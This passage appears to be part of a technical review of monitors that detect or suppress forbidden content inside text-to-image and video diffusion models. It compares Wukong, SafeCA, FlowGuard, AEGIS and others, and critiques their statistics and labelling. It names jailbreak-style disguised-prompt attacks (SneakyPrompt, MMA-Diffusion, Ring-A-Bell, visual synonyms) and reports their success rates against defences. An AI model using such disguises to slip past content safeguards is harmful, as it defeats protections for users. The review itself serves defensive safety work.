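In *AEGIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for the individual heads that carry a concept. They were worried about "visual synonyms", harmless-sounding descriptions such as spilled red paint that produce a picture resembling blood. Working mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they ran a reference prompt for each concept ("A photo of a bloody violent scene" for violence), then computed the cosine similarity between each request's activations and the reference activations at every layer and step.

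This gives far more measurements than prompts, so they used Lasso, a regression with a penalty on the size of its weights. It finds the weights w that minimise

prediction error + λ Σ |wᵢ|

where λ sets how harsh the penalty is. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, and the weights that survive mark the layers and steps that best separate unsafe from harmless requests. Huang and colleagues kept the top 5% of layers and then ran Lasso again on the separate heads inside them. About 10% of the heads carried nearly 70% of the total weight, and violence and nudity relied on different sets of heads.

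Zhang and colleagues found a similar concentration in Flux, where 5% of the heads accounted for 78.2% of the attention to the object named in the prompt. For the word "nude", the sensitive heads were mostly in blocks 6 to 27. In the example they show, cutting the attention to that word in the top 5% of heads removed the nudity, while cutting it in the least sensitive 99% did not.

Huang and colleagues checked their selection by comparing five selected heads with five random ones. For each head, they took the 20 requests most similar to the reference, for a total of 100 per group. When the unsafe requests were visual synonyms, the selected heads' 100 requests included 96 unsafe ones for violence and 100 for nudity, compared with 19 and 9 for the random heads. With explicit prompts, the counts were 100 in both categories for the selected heads, and 56 and 63 for the random heads.

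The last two numbers, for random heads, may be no better than chance. If the mixture held all 300 explicit prompts and all 200 harmless ones that Huang and colleagues collected, picking requests at random would give about 60%. The test also covers only the top 20 requests for each head. It shows that the selected heads put unsafe requests at the top of the ranking, but not how many other unsafe requests they would miss at a sensible threshold.

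Huang and colleagues don't expect the selected heads to carry over to another generator. They repeated the search for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and for Flux, so a builder using their method needs a new list of heads for each model and each concept.

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeDIG, a system designed to handle changes in the kind of forbidden content. SafeDIG ranks candidate positions before any training. At each position, it subtracts the activations of a harmful prompt from those of a minimally rewritten safe version. A position scores higher if this difference aligns with both the text embedding of the harmful category and the image tokens, and if the correction SafeDIG would make there varies little across prompts and steps. It scores lower if it needs more computation.

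They compared three positions on Flux.1 Dev by training on six categories of harm, including violence and self-harm, and then adapting to sexual content with a few examples. They generated ten pictures per prompt and counted the unsafe ones across all seven categories:

| Where SafeDIG intervened | Unsafe pictures | Prompts with at least one unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (unprotected model) | 24.7% | 54.0% |
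| Text encoder | 20.5% | 56.0% |
| Double-stream blocks | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Single-stream blocks | 24.4% | 60.1% |

The double-stream blocks did best, and the single-stream blocks were hardly better than no protection. When violence was the new category, the single-stream blocks did even worse. But none of the positions lowered the share of prompts that gave at least one unsafe picture. The full system, which also chooses the type of correction, lowered that share to 38.0%, so the choice of position was only part of its success.

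UVR reads a single-stream block, while SafeDIG's results are evidence against reading those blocks. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because single-stream blocks make up two thirds of the network and the tenth is only about halfway through. Xue and colleagues also didn't separate attention from the other layers in a block, or one denoising step from another.

More importantly, SafeDIG changes activations, while a monitor only reads them. Changing activations in a late block may fail because the picture is already settled, but that could be when its content is easiest to read. The same caution applies to AEGIS and UVR, which are both designed to suppress content. Their results are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but the detection figures from Li and colleagues are a better guide. Those figures suggest starting near the middle of the network and testing a few blocks on either side.

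Convenience matters too. Liu and colleagues read Stable Diffusion near its output end, next to the layer whose weights Wukong reuses.

### Early steps or late steps

Reading activations at an early step saves more of the computation needed to finish the generation, but the latent is still mostly noise at that point. Li and colleagues tried steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. At a 5% false-alarm rate, step 5 alone caught 88.4% of nudity requests and 85.2% of violence requests. Step 15 alone caught 92.2% overall, and the three steps together caught 94.5%.

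The gap in false alarms was wider. When they set each threshold on 200 separate harmless prompts and tested it on 300 others, the false-alarm rate was 15.9% for step 5, 13.5% for step 10, 10.4% for step 15 and 4.2% for the three combined. Their rule should keep the rate at or below 7.5% on average if both sets of prompts come from the same mix. The single-step detectors all exceeded 7.5%, so the two sets probably differed in some harmless way that affected those detectors more than the combined one.

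Stopping after step 15 cut generation time by 61% to 72%, depending on the model. Deciding at step 5 instead would save at most another 20% of a generation, and only on requests the monitor stops. If 1% of requests are violating and the monitor catches 90% of them, the extra saving is about 0.2% of the service's computation. The share of harmless requests flagged would rise from about 4% to about 16%. Deciding earlier hardly seems worth it, except perhaps in live video.

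Stopping generation after a reading at step 40 of 50 saves at most a fifth of the work, so by then the service might as well finish the picture and run an ordinary output filter on it.

The best step also depends on how the user words the request. Huang and colleagues found that explicit prompts produced strong signals early, while visual synonyms looked like harmless prompts at first and moved towards the violent or nude reference only in the middle of denoising. Li and colleagues tested largely on explicit prompts and machine-optimised attacks, so recall at step 5 may be lower for visual synonyms than they reported.

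In the UVR experiments on Flux, the prompt had most of its influence within the first three of 28 steps, which favours early reading. At the first step, the highest patch score was 0.58 for pictures of Taylor Swift and 0.19 for unrelated harmless ones. For pictures in the style of Van Gogh, it was 0.49, against 0.22. These gaps are encouraging, but with only one number per group, it isn't clear how much the groups overlap. In editing, the uploaded picture keeps feeding into the output for most of the process, so a single early reading is riskier.

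Step numbers don't carry over between models. Flux.1-schnell is a distilled version of Flux made to run in very few steps, so it may not have a step 15. UVR defines its window as a proportion of the schedule. Using patches saved from Flux.1-dev, it cut the share of nude pictures that Flux.1-schnell produced from 42.9% to 14.7%. The best step may also depend on the block, so it makes sense to score blocks and steps together, as Liang and colleagues do for video in SafeCA.

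### The error from picking the best position

The obvious way to choose a block and step is to fit a detector at every combination, test them all, and keep the one that scores best. Its score will be too high if it comes from the same test used to select it.

Suppose 100 combinations of block and step all have a true recall of 90%, and the builder measures each one on 100 violating requests. Each measurement will typically be off by about 3 points by chance. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 will typically measure 96% or 97%, so reporting that figure would overstate recall by 6 or 7 points.

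Picking the best of many detectors can also make a signal appear where there is none. With 50 violating and 50 harmless requests, the AUROC of a useless detector varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058. The best of 1,596 independent useless detectors would score about 0.70. Neighbouring blocks and steps behave alike, so the real inflation is smaller, but even if the choices amounted to only 100 independent tries, the best would score about 0.65. Larger tests reduce this inflation. With 1,000 violating requests instead of 100, the best of the 90% detectors would measure about 92%.

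The results from Li and colleagues probably contain some of this error. Their depth comparison gives 97.6% for nudity at SDXL's middle block, which is also the average of SDXL's six nudity results in their main comparison. The 95.5% for violence on Z-Image also matches its average in the main comparison. So they compared layers on the same prompts that produced their headline figures. Their comparisons of steps and statistics match the headline average too. If they used these comparisons to choose the layer, step and statistic, the headline figures are a little too high.

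The reported score is probably not inflated by much. The middle block is a natural choice for a U-Net regardless of the data, and a few points of inflation couldn't explain the lead of about 15 points over the nearest rival on the two transformers. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 the lead is only 4 points, so inflation might matter there.

The remedy is a separate test set. The builder splits the labelled requests into three parts, fits the detectors on the first, uses the second to choose the block, step and statistic, and tests the chosen detector once on the third. All the pictures from one prompt have to stay in the same part, because otherwise the detector can do well by recognising the prompt.

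AEGIS comes closer to this. Huang and colleagues chose their heads using 60 unsafe and 60 harmless prompts per concept, and checked by hand that their training prompts did not overlap with the 89 nudity and 121 violence prompts in the test set. They also tested on explicit and adversarial prompts from other sources, a harder test than holding out part of one collection.

The weak point is the small search set of 60 prompts. When two heads carry nearly the same information, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the other somewhat arbitrarily, so a different 60 prompts might have produced a different list. A builder can check this by repeating the search on random halves of the data, then keep the positions selected in most runs.

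If there are too few examples for separate training, validation and test sets, the builder can hold out a fifth of the prompts, run the whole search on the rest, test the best combination on the held-out fifth, and repeat this for each of the other fifths. The builder has to redo the search each time, because choosing the block on all the data and then cross-validating only the probe lets the held-out prompts influence the choice and biases the test result.

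A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the builder switches to another block after a disappointing result and tests again, the test set has helped choose the block and is no longer an independent check on the monitor. A team that refits its monitor for a new model every couple of months will regularly need fresh test prompts and should budget for them.

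## Building a detector from labelled examples

Once the builder has a shortlist of blocks and steps, the next job is to train a classifier on generations that somebody has already marked as forbidden or harmless. The procedure is much the same whatever the classifier reads:

1. Collect prompts that tend to produce forbidden pictures, and harmless prompts that resemble them.
2. Generate several pictures from each prompt, and record the random seed, the model version and the settings.
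3. Label each finished picture without looking at the prompt.
4. Save the activations at the shortlisted blocks and steps.
5. Train a small classifier on them, leaving the generator's own weights alone.
6. Test it on prompts that somebody else collected.

The seed is the number that determines the starting noise. With the same prompt, seed, model and settings, the generator produces the same picture, apart from small numerical differences between machines. A builder who later wants activations from a different block can therefore rerun the generations and keep the old labels.

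### Labelling the picture, not the prompt

Prompts about forbidden things often produce harmless pictures. In the dataset that Liu and colleagues built for Wukong, GPT-4o-mini found forbidden content in 83% of the pictures from violence prompts but only 21% of those from harassment prompts. They also generated pictures from I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts by real users that much of this research relies on, and only 32% were unsafe. Video generators behave similarly. In *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed online participants 2,112 clips made from prompts already known to be unsafe, and counted 937 of them (44%) as unsafe.

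A large share of the labels would therefore be wrong for a detector trained on prompt labels. This is a problem for In-Generation Detection, a monitor that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Seeing It Before It Happens*. They define a positive example as one whose picture contains forbidden content, but they used 1,400 prompts from I2P as the positives and 1,400 captions from MS COCO, a set of ordinary photographs with descriptions, as the negatives. If their generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, behaves similarly to the SDXL model that Liu and colleagues used, most of the "forbidden" examples produced acceptable pictures.

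The two collections also differ in ways that have nothing to do with safety. I2P comes from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated art, while COCO captions describe everyday photographs. The classifier may have partly learned to tell art prompts from photo captions. Against this, Yang, Shi and colleagues also tested it on 500 toxic prompts from the forum 4chan, which earlier researchers had chosen partly because their grammar resembled COCO captions. The AUROC was 0.948, almost the same as the 0.955 on I2P, so style can't be the whole explanation. (They tested on a set of Lexica prompts too, but that is hardly a new source when I2P comes from the same site.)

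Labelling by picture and seed also produces very hard negatives without extra work. When one prompt gives six forbidden pictures and four harmless ones, a classifier can't separate them by recognising the prompt. This suggests a stricter test than the usual one, in which the builder computes the AUROC only over pairs of pictures from the same prompt, one forbidden and one harmless. Any prompt filter would score exactly 0.5 on such pairs, so whatever a monitor scores above 0.5 must come from the picture. Liu and colleagues had ten pictures per prompt, enough for this test, but they drew only one seed per prompt for testing and reported an ordinary AUROC.

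A detector's measured accuracy also depends on who or what labels the examples. *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar, 2026) scored a generator on I2P with two automatic labellers. NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts, flagged 56.3% of the pictures. Qwen-VL, a vision-language model asked for a general safety judgement, flagged 8.1%. A probe trained on NudeNet's labels would score badly against Qwen-VL's, even if it had learned to reproduce NudeNet's perfectly.

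Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the prompts and to label both the training and test pictures. Their scores therefore measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, and any of its mistakes that Wukong copies count as successes. In FlowGuard, Yang and colleagues had a vision-language model label the training pictures and people label the test pictures. This design is better because the labelling model's errors lower the final score. They told the model to call a picture unsafe if there was any reasonable doubt, so the training labels probably err towards unsafe.

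None of this requires enormous resources for still images. By Liu and colleagues' timings, a picture takes about 7.9 seconds, so their 76,400 pictures would take roughly a week on one graphics card. Storage can be a bigger problem than computing time. The layer that Wukong reads has 4,096 image positions with 640 numbers each, which is about 5 megabytes per picture at 16-bit precision, or 400 gigabytes for the whole dataset if activations are saved from only one block at one step.

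### How Wukong turns activations into a score

Wukong lets SDXL complete nine of its 50 denoising steps and most of the tenth, up to the last cross-attention layer. The network then holds one vector for each position in a 64 × 64 grid. The last cross-attention layer normally matches these positions with the words of the user's prompt. Wukong also matches them with seven fixed words, one for each forbidden category. Liu and colleagues wanted single words, so they used "Illegal" for illegal activity and "Wound" for self-harm.

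The calculation is the attention formula with the roles swapped:

Q = seven word vectors × the U-Net's key matrix

K = 4,096 position vectors × the U-Net's query matrix

V = 4,096 position vectors × a new matrix

F = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here the words supply the queries and the image positions supply the keys and values, so the softmax spreads each word's total weight of 1 over the positions in the picture. The result F has seven rows, each an average of the picture's features weighted towards the positions that match one word. If "sexual" matches 400 of the 4,096 positions strongly and the rest hardly at all, its row mostly describes those 400. In a plain average over the whole picture, they would get only about a tenth of the weight.

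A small network then turns each row into a probability, and Wukong flags the request if the highest of the seven is above 0.5. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy,

loss = −Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 if GPT-4o-mini found category i in the picture and pᵢ is Wukong's probability for it. Giving a probability of 0.9 to a category that is present adds 0.11 to the loss, and giving it 0.1 adds 2.30.

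The word vectors and the two matrices borrowed from the U-Net stay fixed during training, so little is left to fit. The paper is inconsistent about whether the new matrix is also fixed. Liu and colleagues call it trainable in one place, but elsewhere they list only the layers after F as trainable and recommend computing F in advance, which works only if the matrix never changes. Computing F in advance would save disk space, because F has just 7 × 640 numbers per picture and the whole dataset would fit in under a gigabyte.

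Replacing Wukong's attention weights with a plain average lowered its performance, as did training on a single safe-or-unsafe label instead of seven categories. Removing the small feed-forward network after F lowered performance the most, which suggests that the features need further processing before a simple classifier can separate them.

### Wukong's results

Liu and colleagues compared Wukong with seven text filters. The best of them on every test set was OpenAI's moderation model, run on the prompt alone:

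| Test prompts | Wukong AUROC | OpenAI moderation AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, held out from training | 0.955 | 0.783 |
| I2P | 0.877 | 0.818 |
| CoPro (prompts written by a language model) | 0.936 | 0.838 |
| Disguised with MMA-Diffusion | 0.834 | 0.651 |
| Disguised with SneakyPrompt | 0.879 | 0.579 |
| Disguised with Ring-A-Bell | 0.918 | 0.593 |

The 0.955 score comes from the least demanding of these tests. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 prompts around each of 50 concepts per category, so if Liu and colleagues split the prompts at random, nearly every concept in the test set also appears in training. I2P and CoPro are better tests of how the detector handles new prompts, though a fall from 0.955 to 0.877 can have several causes.

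Part of Wukong's lead over the text filters is built in, because they don't get the seed. A comparison with an output filter would be more informative. Liu and colleagues describe Wukong's accuracy in the abstract as comparable to that of image filters, but explain in an appendix that they didn't compare accuracy with any.

Some of the other figures in the paper are inconsistent. F1, a common single score for a detector, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R). On the paper's own test set, a precision of 0.941 and a recall of 0.906 give an F1 of 0.923, but the paper reports 0.914. On I2P, the calculation gives 0.824, but the paper reports 0.812, the same value it reports for recall.

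These gaps are small, but their likely explanation could matter. Researchers sometimes compute precision, recall and F1 separately for the unsafe and the harmless pictures and then average each one, and an averaged F1 need not be the harmonic mean of the other two averages. If that happened here, the reported recall is the average of the share of unsafe pictures that Wukong caught and the share of harmless ones that it let through. On I2P, the reported recall of 0.812 and accuracy of 0.858 would then mean that Wukong caught only about 68% of the unsafe pictures, assuming that 32% of the test pictures were unsafe. Publishing the four raw counts for a detector would prevent this kind of doubt.

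### How much time Wukong saves

Liu and colleagues timed each part of the process on one Nvidia A5000 graphics card. Setting up takes 0.401 seconds. A full denoising step takes 0.140 seconds, of which 0.117 comes before the point where Wukong reads the features. The classifier takes 0.124 seconds. So a decision at step 10 arrives after

0.401 + 9 × 0.140 + (0.117 + 0.124) = 1.9 seconds.

The Wukong paper compares this with "over 10 seconds" for generating the full picture and running an image filter, and concludes that Wukong is more than five times as fast. By the paper's own timings, 50 steps plus 0.457 seconds for the decoder take about 7.9 seconds, so the image filter would have to take the remaining two seconds or more. Wukong's decision is about four times as fast as generation alone.

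The classifier adds 1.6% to the computation for every picture, and stopping at step 10 avoids about 77% of the work. If Wukong catches 90% of violating requests, it saves computation overall only if more than about 2.3% of all requests are violating. The classifier takes 0.124 seconds, which is a lot for such a small network, so a better implementation could probably lower that threshold.

Wukong could also classify outputs earlier. Its AUROC was above 0.7 at the first step on every dataset and peaked within the first ten steps.

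### Detectors that read something else

Other groups have trained detectors on quite different inputs, and their results are hard to rank because the labels, generators and scores all differ:

| Detector | What it reads | When | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong, by Liu and colleagues | U-Net features, weighted by attention | Step 10 of 50 | GPT-4o-mini, per picture | AUROC 0.88 to 0.95 on undisguised prompts |
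| In-Generation Detection, by Yang, Shi and colleagues | Predicted noise | Step 5 of 50 | Source of the prompt | AUROC 0.95 on I2P |
| FlowGuard, by Yang and colleagues | Noisy latent, roughly decoded | Step 20 of 50 | People, per test picture | F1 0.86 to 0.90 on generators from training, 0.74 to 0.88 on new ones |
| Introspective attention modulation, by Azam and colleagues | Attention weights | Every step | Labelled pairs of text and picture | No detection score |

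In-Generation Detection has the simplest detector. At step 5 of generation, it takes the noise the network has just predicted, flattens it into a list of numbers, and passes it to a five-layer classifier. Its accuracy was 91.0% on ordinary I2P prompts and 93.9% on a set of mostly disguised prompts, an average of 92.5%. At a threshold that caught 95% of the I2P prompts, it also flagged 26% of the harmless captions.

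That 26% is uncertain. The test included 100 undisguised sexual prompts from I2P, for which the false-alarm rate at 95% recall was also 26%. A separate batch of 200 undisguised sexual prompts from the same collection gave 6%. With only 100 prompts, the threshold depends on the few lowest-scoring ones, so the rate can swing widely. The paper rules out overlap between the two test batches but not between the batch of 200 and the 200 sexual prompts in the training set, and any overlap would make the 6% too low.

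Its AUROC also varied oddly across steps, falling from 0.955 at step 5 to 0.883 at step 15 and then rising to 0.962 at step 50, whereas Li and colleagues found that detection improved between steps 5 and 15. The classifier may mostly pick up the prompt at step 5 and later have to rely on the picture, which many of its labels don't match, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Yang, Shi and colleagues also tried a classifier with three layers instead of five. Its AUROC was slightly better, at 0.965, but its accuracy was 50.15%, no better than chance. The three-layer version ranked the requests well but put nearly all of its scores on the same side of the 0.5 cutoff. They chose the five-layer version for its accuracy, but moving the cutoff might have made the three-layer version accurate too.

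Yang and colleagues trained FlowGuard's shared classifier on pictures from five models, starting with the almost clean pictures from late steps and gradually moving to noisier ones. They blur each decoded picture to suppress the noise. Adding a new generator requires no safety labels, only pairs of latents and pictures to fit its rough decoder.

FlowGuard works on generators it was not trained on, but unevenly. At step 20, it caught 87% of the unsafe pictures from Qwen-Image, but only 66% from SDXL and 65% from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its F1 scores should also be read with care, because F1 depends on the share of test pictures that are unsafe. For Qwen-Image, that share was 71%, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.83, not far below FlowGuard's 0.88. For SDXL, flagging everything would score 0.67, compared with FlowGuard's 0.74.

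The claimed speedup from the rough decoder also looks too large. Yang and colleagues report 8.1 seconds for the standard decoder and 0.2 for theirs, but Liu and colleagues measured 0.457 seconds for decoding a full SDXL picture on a weaker graphics card. Perhaps the 8.1 seconds covers many decodings. The rough decoder still takes less compute, and it used far less memory, but a monitor that reads only one step could probably use the standard one.

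Introspective attention modulation is the closest of the four to a plain probe on attention. For every head in every block of Flux.1-dev, Azam and colleagues fit a logistic regression on the attention weights, with the same kind of penalty as Lasso so that most coefficients become zero. The score for a picture is

score = Σ over blocks and heads of ⟨A, W⟩

where A is the table of attention weights, W is a table of learned coefficients of the same size, and ⟨A, W⟩ means multiplying them cell by cell and adding up the results.

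The formula as written has a weakness because W gives the column for the fifth text token the same coefficients in every prompt, even though that token might be "woman" in one prompt and "dog" in the next. The method may average the tables first, but the paper doesn't describe that.

Azam and colleagues use the score to steer attention away from unsafe patterns during generation, not to flag requests, so they report how the pictures changed. They tested the method on Flux with a LoRA adapter made for explicit pictures. The share of pictures in which NudeNet found nudity fell from 56.3% to 39.6% on I2P prompts and from 81.5% to 70.5% on SneakyPrompt prompts. The regressions must have captured something about nudity for this to work, but we can't tell from these results whether the weak effect comes from a poor detector or a poor way of steering. The paper also reverses Flux's block counts,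 which matters for reimplementing the method. Flux has 19 dual-stream blocks and 38 single-stream ones.

### Detectors for video

Pang and colleagues built the earliest of the video monitors, Latent Variable Defense, in 2024. At each denoising step, the network's predicted noise can be subtracted from the current latent to estimate the finished clip:

estimated clean latent = (current latent − √(1 − ᾱ) × predicted noise) / √ᾱ

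Here ᾱ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the noise disappears. Latent Variable Defense decodes this estimate into a preview and gives it to a video classifier. It uses a separate classifier for each of five categories, such as pornographic or violent, at each of the 50 steps, so every generator needs 250 classifiers. The monitor combines their outputs by voting. With 20 steps and a cutoff of 0.6, for example, it flags a clip if at least 12 of the first 20 votes are "unsafe".

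With those settings, it caught 99% of the unsafe clips from the generator MagicTime with 2% false alarms. It caught 95% for AnimateDiff with 12% false alarms, and 94% for VideoCrafter with 13%. Pang and colleagues chose the settings using these same results, so the figures are probably a little too good.

The paper reports 99% accuracy and a tenfold saving in time, but these come from different settings. Generating a MagicTime clip takes 85 seconds. Stopping after three steps takes only 5 seconds but gives 90% accuracy, and reaching 99% takes 20 steps and 34 seconds. The timing table also appears to cover only the generator, not the time spent decoding a preview and running a video classifier at each step.

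Pang and colleagues then tried the same classifiers, without retraining, on clips that AnimateDiff made from an uploaded image. Recall fell from 74% on text prompts to 21% when all 20 votes had to agree, but only from 95% to 87% under the looser 12-vote rule. In the 2024 version of the paper, they described accuracy on disguised prompts and uploaded images as nearly 1.0. They changed this to above 0.90 in the conference version (Pang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), and the lower figure fits their results better.

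Khatri and Prabhu (2026), in *Latent Space Probing for Adult Content Detection in Video Generative Models*, attached a probe to CogVideoX, an open video generator. The probe reads the latent after the last denoising step, just before the decoder. It reached an F1 of 97.3% and added 4 to 6 milliseconds.

This takes little compute and keeps a finished latent from becoming a watchable clip, but it saves only the decoding, because denoising is already finished. The test was also easier than it sounds. Khatri and Prabhu trained and tested the probe on real footage, 11,039 ten-second clips cut from 91 adult videos and 69 YouTube videos, so the F1 doesn't show how well it works on clips that CogVideoX generates. The two sources could differ in lighting, camera work or compression, and a classifier could use any of these. The split correctly kept all the clips from one video together, but the 1,103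 test clips, about a tenth of the total, come from only around 16 videos.

### What attention features add to plain latents

The CogVideoX probe suggests that plain latents hold plenty of information about content once the noise is gone. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) suggests the same for images. It presents a version of CLIP that takes latents as input without decoding them. When used to steer SDXL-Turbo, which can generate an image in one step, this model was slightly better at reducing violent and shocking images than an ordinary CLIP model applied to the decoded images.

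Early in denoising the situation is different. The latent at each step is a mixture:

current latent = √ᾱ × clean latent + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

When ᾱ is 0.05, the clean part has a weight of 0.22 and the noise 0.97, so a classifier on the raw latent has to recognise the picture under noise more than four times as strong. The network's internal features come after many layers trained to separate the two, and the predicted noise contains much of the same information in another form. This may be why In-Generation Detection could work at step 5 and Wukong at step 10, while FlowGuard, which decodes the noisy latent, needed a blur and reported its main results at step 20. FlowGuard might do better at early steps if it decoded the estimated clean latent instead, which would add almost no computation because the network has already predicted the noise.

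Attention weights locate a named category in the picture, so they should help most with small objects, like a weapon in the corner of a crowded scene. The only direct evidence is a test by Liu and colleagues, who removed the attention weights from their detector. It showed that the weights helped, but not by how much on small objects. Both versions of the detector summarised U-Net features, so the test also didn't compare attention features with plain latents.

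The missing experiment would compare decoded latents with attention features, using the same pictures, labels, step and classifier size. Liu and colleagues didn't run it, and Yang and colleagues left Wukong out of their FlowGuard comparison because its data was unavailable and it can't be transferred between models. For now, a builder who can wait until step 20 should probably start with decoded latents, which are easier to move to the next generator, and add attention features only if a test on their own pictures shows they catch more.

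## Building a detector from harmless examples alone

Wukong and the other detectors described so far learned from examples labelled as forbidden. A builder can't lawfully collect such examples for some material, and none exist for a disguise that nobody has invented yet. The builder can instead record the activations of many harmless requests, called the reference set, and flag any request whose activations lie far from theirs.

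Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that a defender may do better to describe ordinary use, which fills a fairly compact region, because attackers can keep inventing new kinds of harmful request. They built a text filter this way from about 40,000 harmless instructions. It filters prompts using the output of text encoders, but the same reasoning applies to a generator's activations.

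The method builds a detector without violating examples, but testing the detector still requires violating generations or stand-ins for them. With harmless requests alone, a builder can measure only the false-alarm rate, not recall.

### Measuring distance from normal

For a single number, the usual measure is the normalised offset:

z = (reading − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from the reference set. If a channel averages 10 on harmless requests with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 16 has z = 3.

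Checking each channel separately misses unusual combinations. Suppose two channels both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Readings of (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have offsets of only 1, but the second pair almost never occurs. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of readings, μ is the list of means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the channels vary together. D is 1.0 for the first pair and 4.5 for the second.

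Estimating the covariance matrix takes many examples. With 64 harmless requests and several hundred channels, the estimate has no inverse, so the formula can't be used directly. One fix is to drop the correlations and keep only the variances, which gives the two pairs above the same distance of 1.4. Another is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a much simpler one.

A single mean also describes harmless traffic badly when that traffic falls into groups. If portraits give readings near 2 and landscapes near 8, the mean is 5, so a reading of 5 counts as normal even though no harmless request produced it. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* by sorting the harmless examples into clusters and measuring the distance from a new input to the centre of the nearest cluster.

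### How SafeCA works

SafeCA, by Liang and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to build a detector inside a video generator using only harmless examples. It is a defence that identifies unusual activations, weakens them and lets the generation continue.

It starts with the cross-attention output, averaged over all N image positions:

pooled output = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Vⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to word j, and Vⱼ is the value of word j. The result is one list of numbers for each block and step. Averaging keeps this result small but dilutes anything confined to a small area. Wukong's attention weights avoid this problem.

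Liang and colleagues run harmless prompts through the generator and, at each chosen block and step, store the mean and variance of the activations, the main directions in which they vary, and a threshold τ. The threshold is a high percentile of the harmless prompts' offsets, and they suggest the 85th. If the activations follow a bell curve, that is about 1.04 standard deviations above the mean.

During a new generation, SafeCA computes z for each reading. Below the threshold it does nothing. Above it, it applies a gate:

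gate = exp(−0.7 × (z − τ))

With a threshold of 1, the gate is exp(−1.4), or 0.25, when z = 3, and 0.70 when z = 1.5. The formula acts only on unusually high readings, so unusually low ones pass through.

SafeCA multiplies the keys and values of the prompt's words by the gate. A gate of 0.25 on a word's value reduces that word's contribution to a quarter. A gate on the word's key moves its match scores towards zero, which lowers its attention weight where the score was positive and raises it where the score was negative. The published equations are incomplete here, because the gate has a separate entry for each word but the pooled output does not. Anyone rebuilding SafeCA would probably need the code.

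Two other corrections are milder. The first limits each reading to within 0.2 standard deviations of the harmless mean and scales the keys and values to match. In the example above, it would reduce a reading of 16 to 10.4, a factor of 0.65, so the combined gate would be 0.16. The second compares the whole pattern with the stored directions and, with the published setting, should weaken the pattern by no more than 5%.

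### Where SafeCA looks, and why

Liang and colleagues chose the blocks and steps by comparing 128 disguised prompts with 128 harmless ones, which they describe as matched in subject matter. They recorded cross-attention features at 20 denoising steps in 28 blocks, and computed the ratio of the distance between the two groups to the spread within them. This ratio grew steadily over the denoising steps and was largest in the deep blocks at the final step.

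This shows that the averages of the two groups diverge. It is weaker evidence about individual requests, because the study reports ratios instead of the AUROC, or the recall at some false-alarm rate, that a detector builder would want.

SafeCA then reads the first 60 steps, although the separation was strongest at the last one. Reading early makes sense for a defence, because it can't correct a clip that is already finished. But the schedule presumably has 100 steps, since the last is numbered 99, so a monitor that waited for all 60 readings could save at most 40% of the denoising. Nobody has reported how well a monitor would do with only the first 10 or 20 steps.

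SafeCA uses the 16 of 28 blocks that differ most between disguised and harmless prompts. Its means, variances and thresholds come from harmless prompts, but choosing the blocks also required disguised ones, so the claim that it needs only harmless examples is not quite right. The 128 disguised prompts came from T2VSafetyBench and SafeWatch, which also supplied the main tests. If those prompts stayed in the test sets, the results are somewhat inflated.

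Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a reason to expect this kind of borrowing. In image classifiers, they used Mahalanobis distance to measure how far each new picture's features lay from those of the training pictures. Detection improved by more than 10 AUROC points on average when they kept only the directions that best separated normal pictures from unusual ones. But they needed the unusual pictures to find those directions, and the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others.

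If this carries over to generators, SafeCA's 16 blocks may suit its own test prompts but be a poor choice for something quite different. A builder with no violating examples can keep the blocks whose readings on harmless examples are most stable, but those blocks aren't necessarily informative.

### What SafeCA achieved

Liang and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of malicious prompts that produced a forbidden video:

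| Prompts | Undefended | With SafeCA |
|---|---|---|
| T2VSafetyBench | 54.3% | 23.9% |
| Disguised with SneakyPrompt | 57.1% | 18.3% |
| Disguised with AutoDAN | 61.1% | 20.5% |
| Disguised with DACA | 25.6% | 9.5% |
| Disguised with T2V-OptJail | 59.3% | 24.3% |
| SafeWatch | 28.3% | 13.3% |

On the 280 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, SafeCA reduced the number of forbidden videos from 152 to 67. Human raters found a similar drop, from 47.8% to 21.1%. SafeCA added 0.1 seconds per video, compared with 17 seconds for T2VShield, which rewrites the prompt and inspects the finished clip.

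The paper's headline reduction of about 20% is relative to T2VShield, not to having no defence. On Open-Sora, attack success was 52.3% with no defence, 29.5% with T2VShield and 23.4% with SafeCA, so SafeCA cut attack success by 55% compared with no defence. Its lead over T2VShield was about 6 percentage points on Open-Sora and under 2 points on SafeWatch. The SafeWatch gap is about five videos out of 300 and could easily be chance.

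A table of attack success doesn't show a detector's recall. SafeCA prevented 85 of the 152 forbidden videos in the first row, but it didn't necessarily recognise 85 requests and miss 67. It weakens whatever looks unusual in every request, and small changes that no sensible threshold would have flagged probably made some forbidden videos acceptable. Liang and colleagues don't report what share of malicious or harmless requests their readings would flag.

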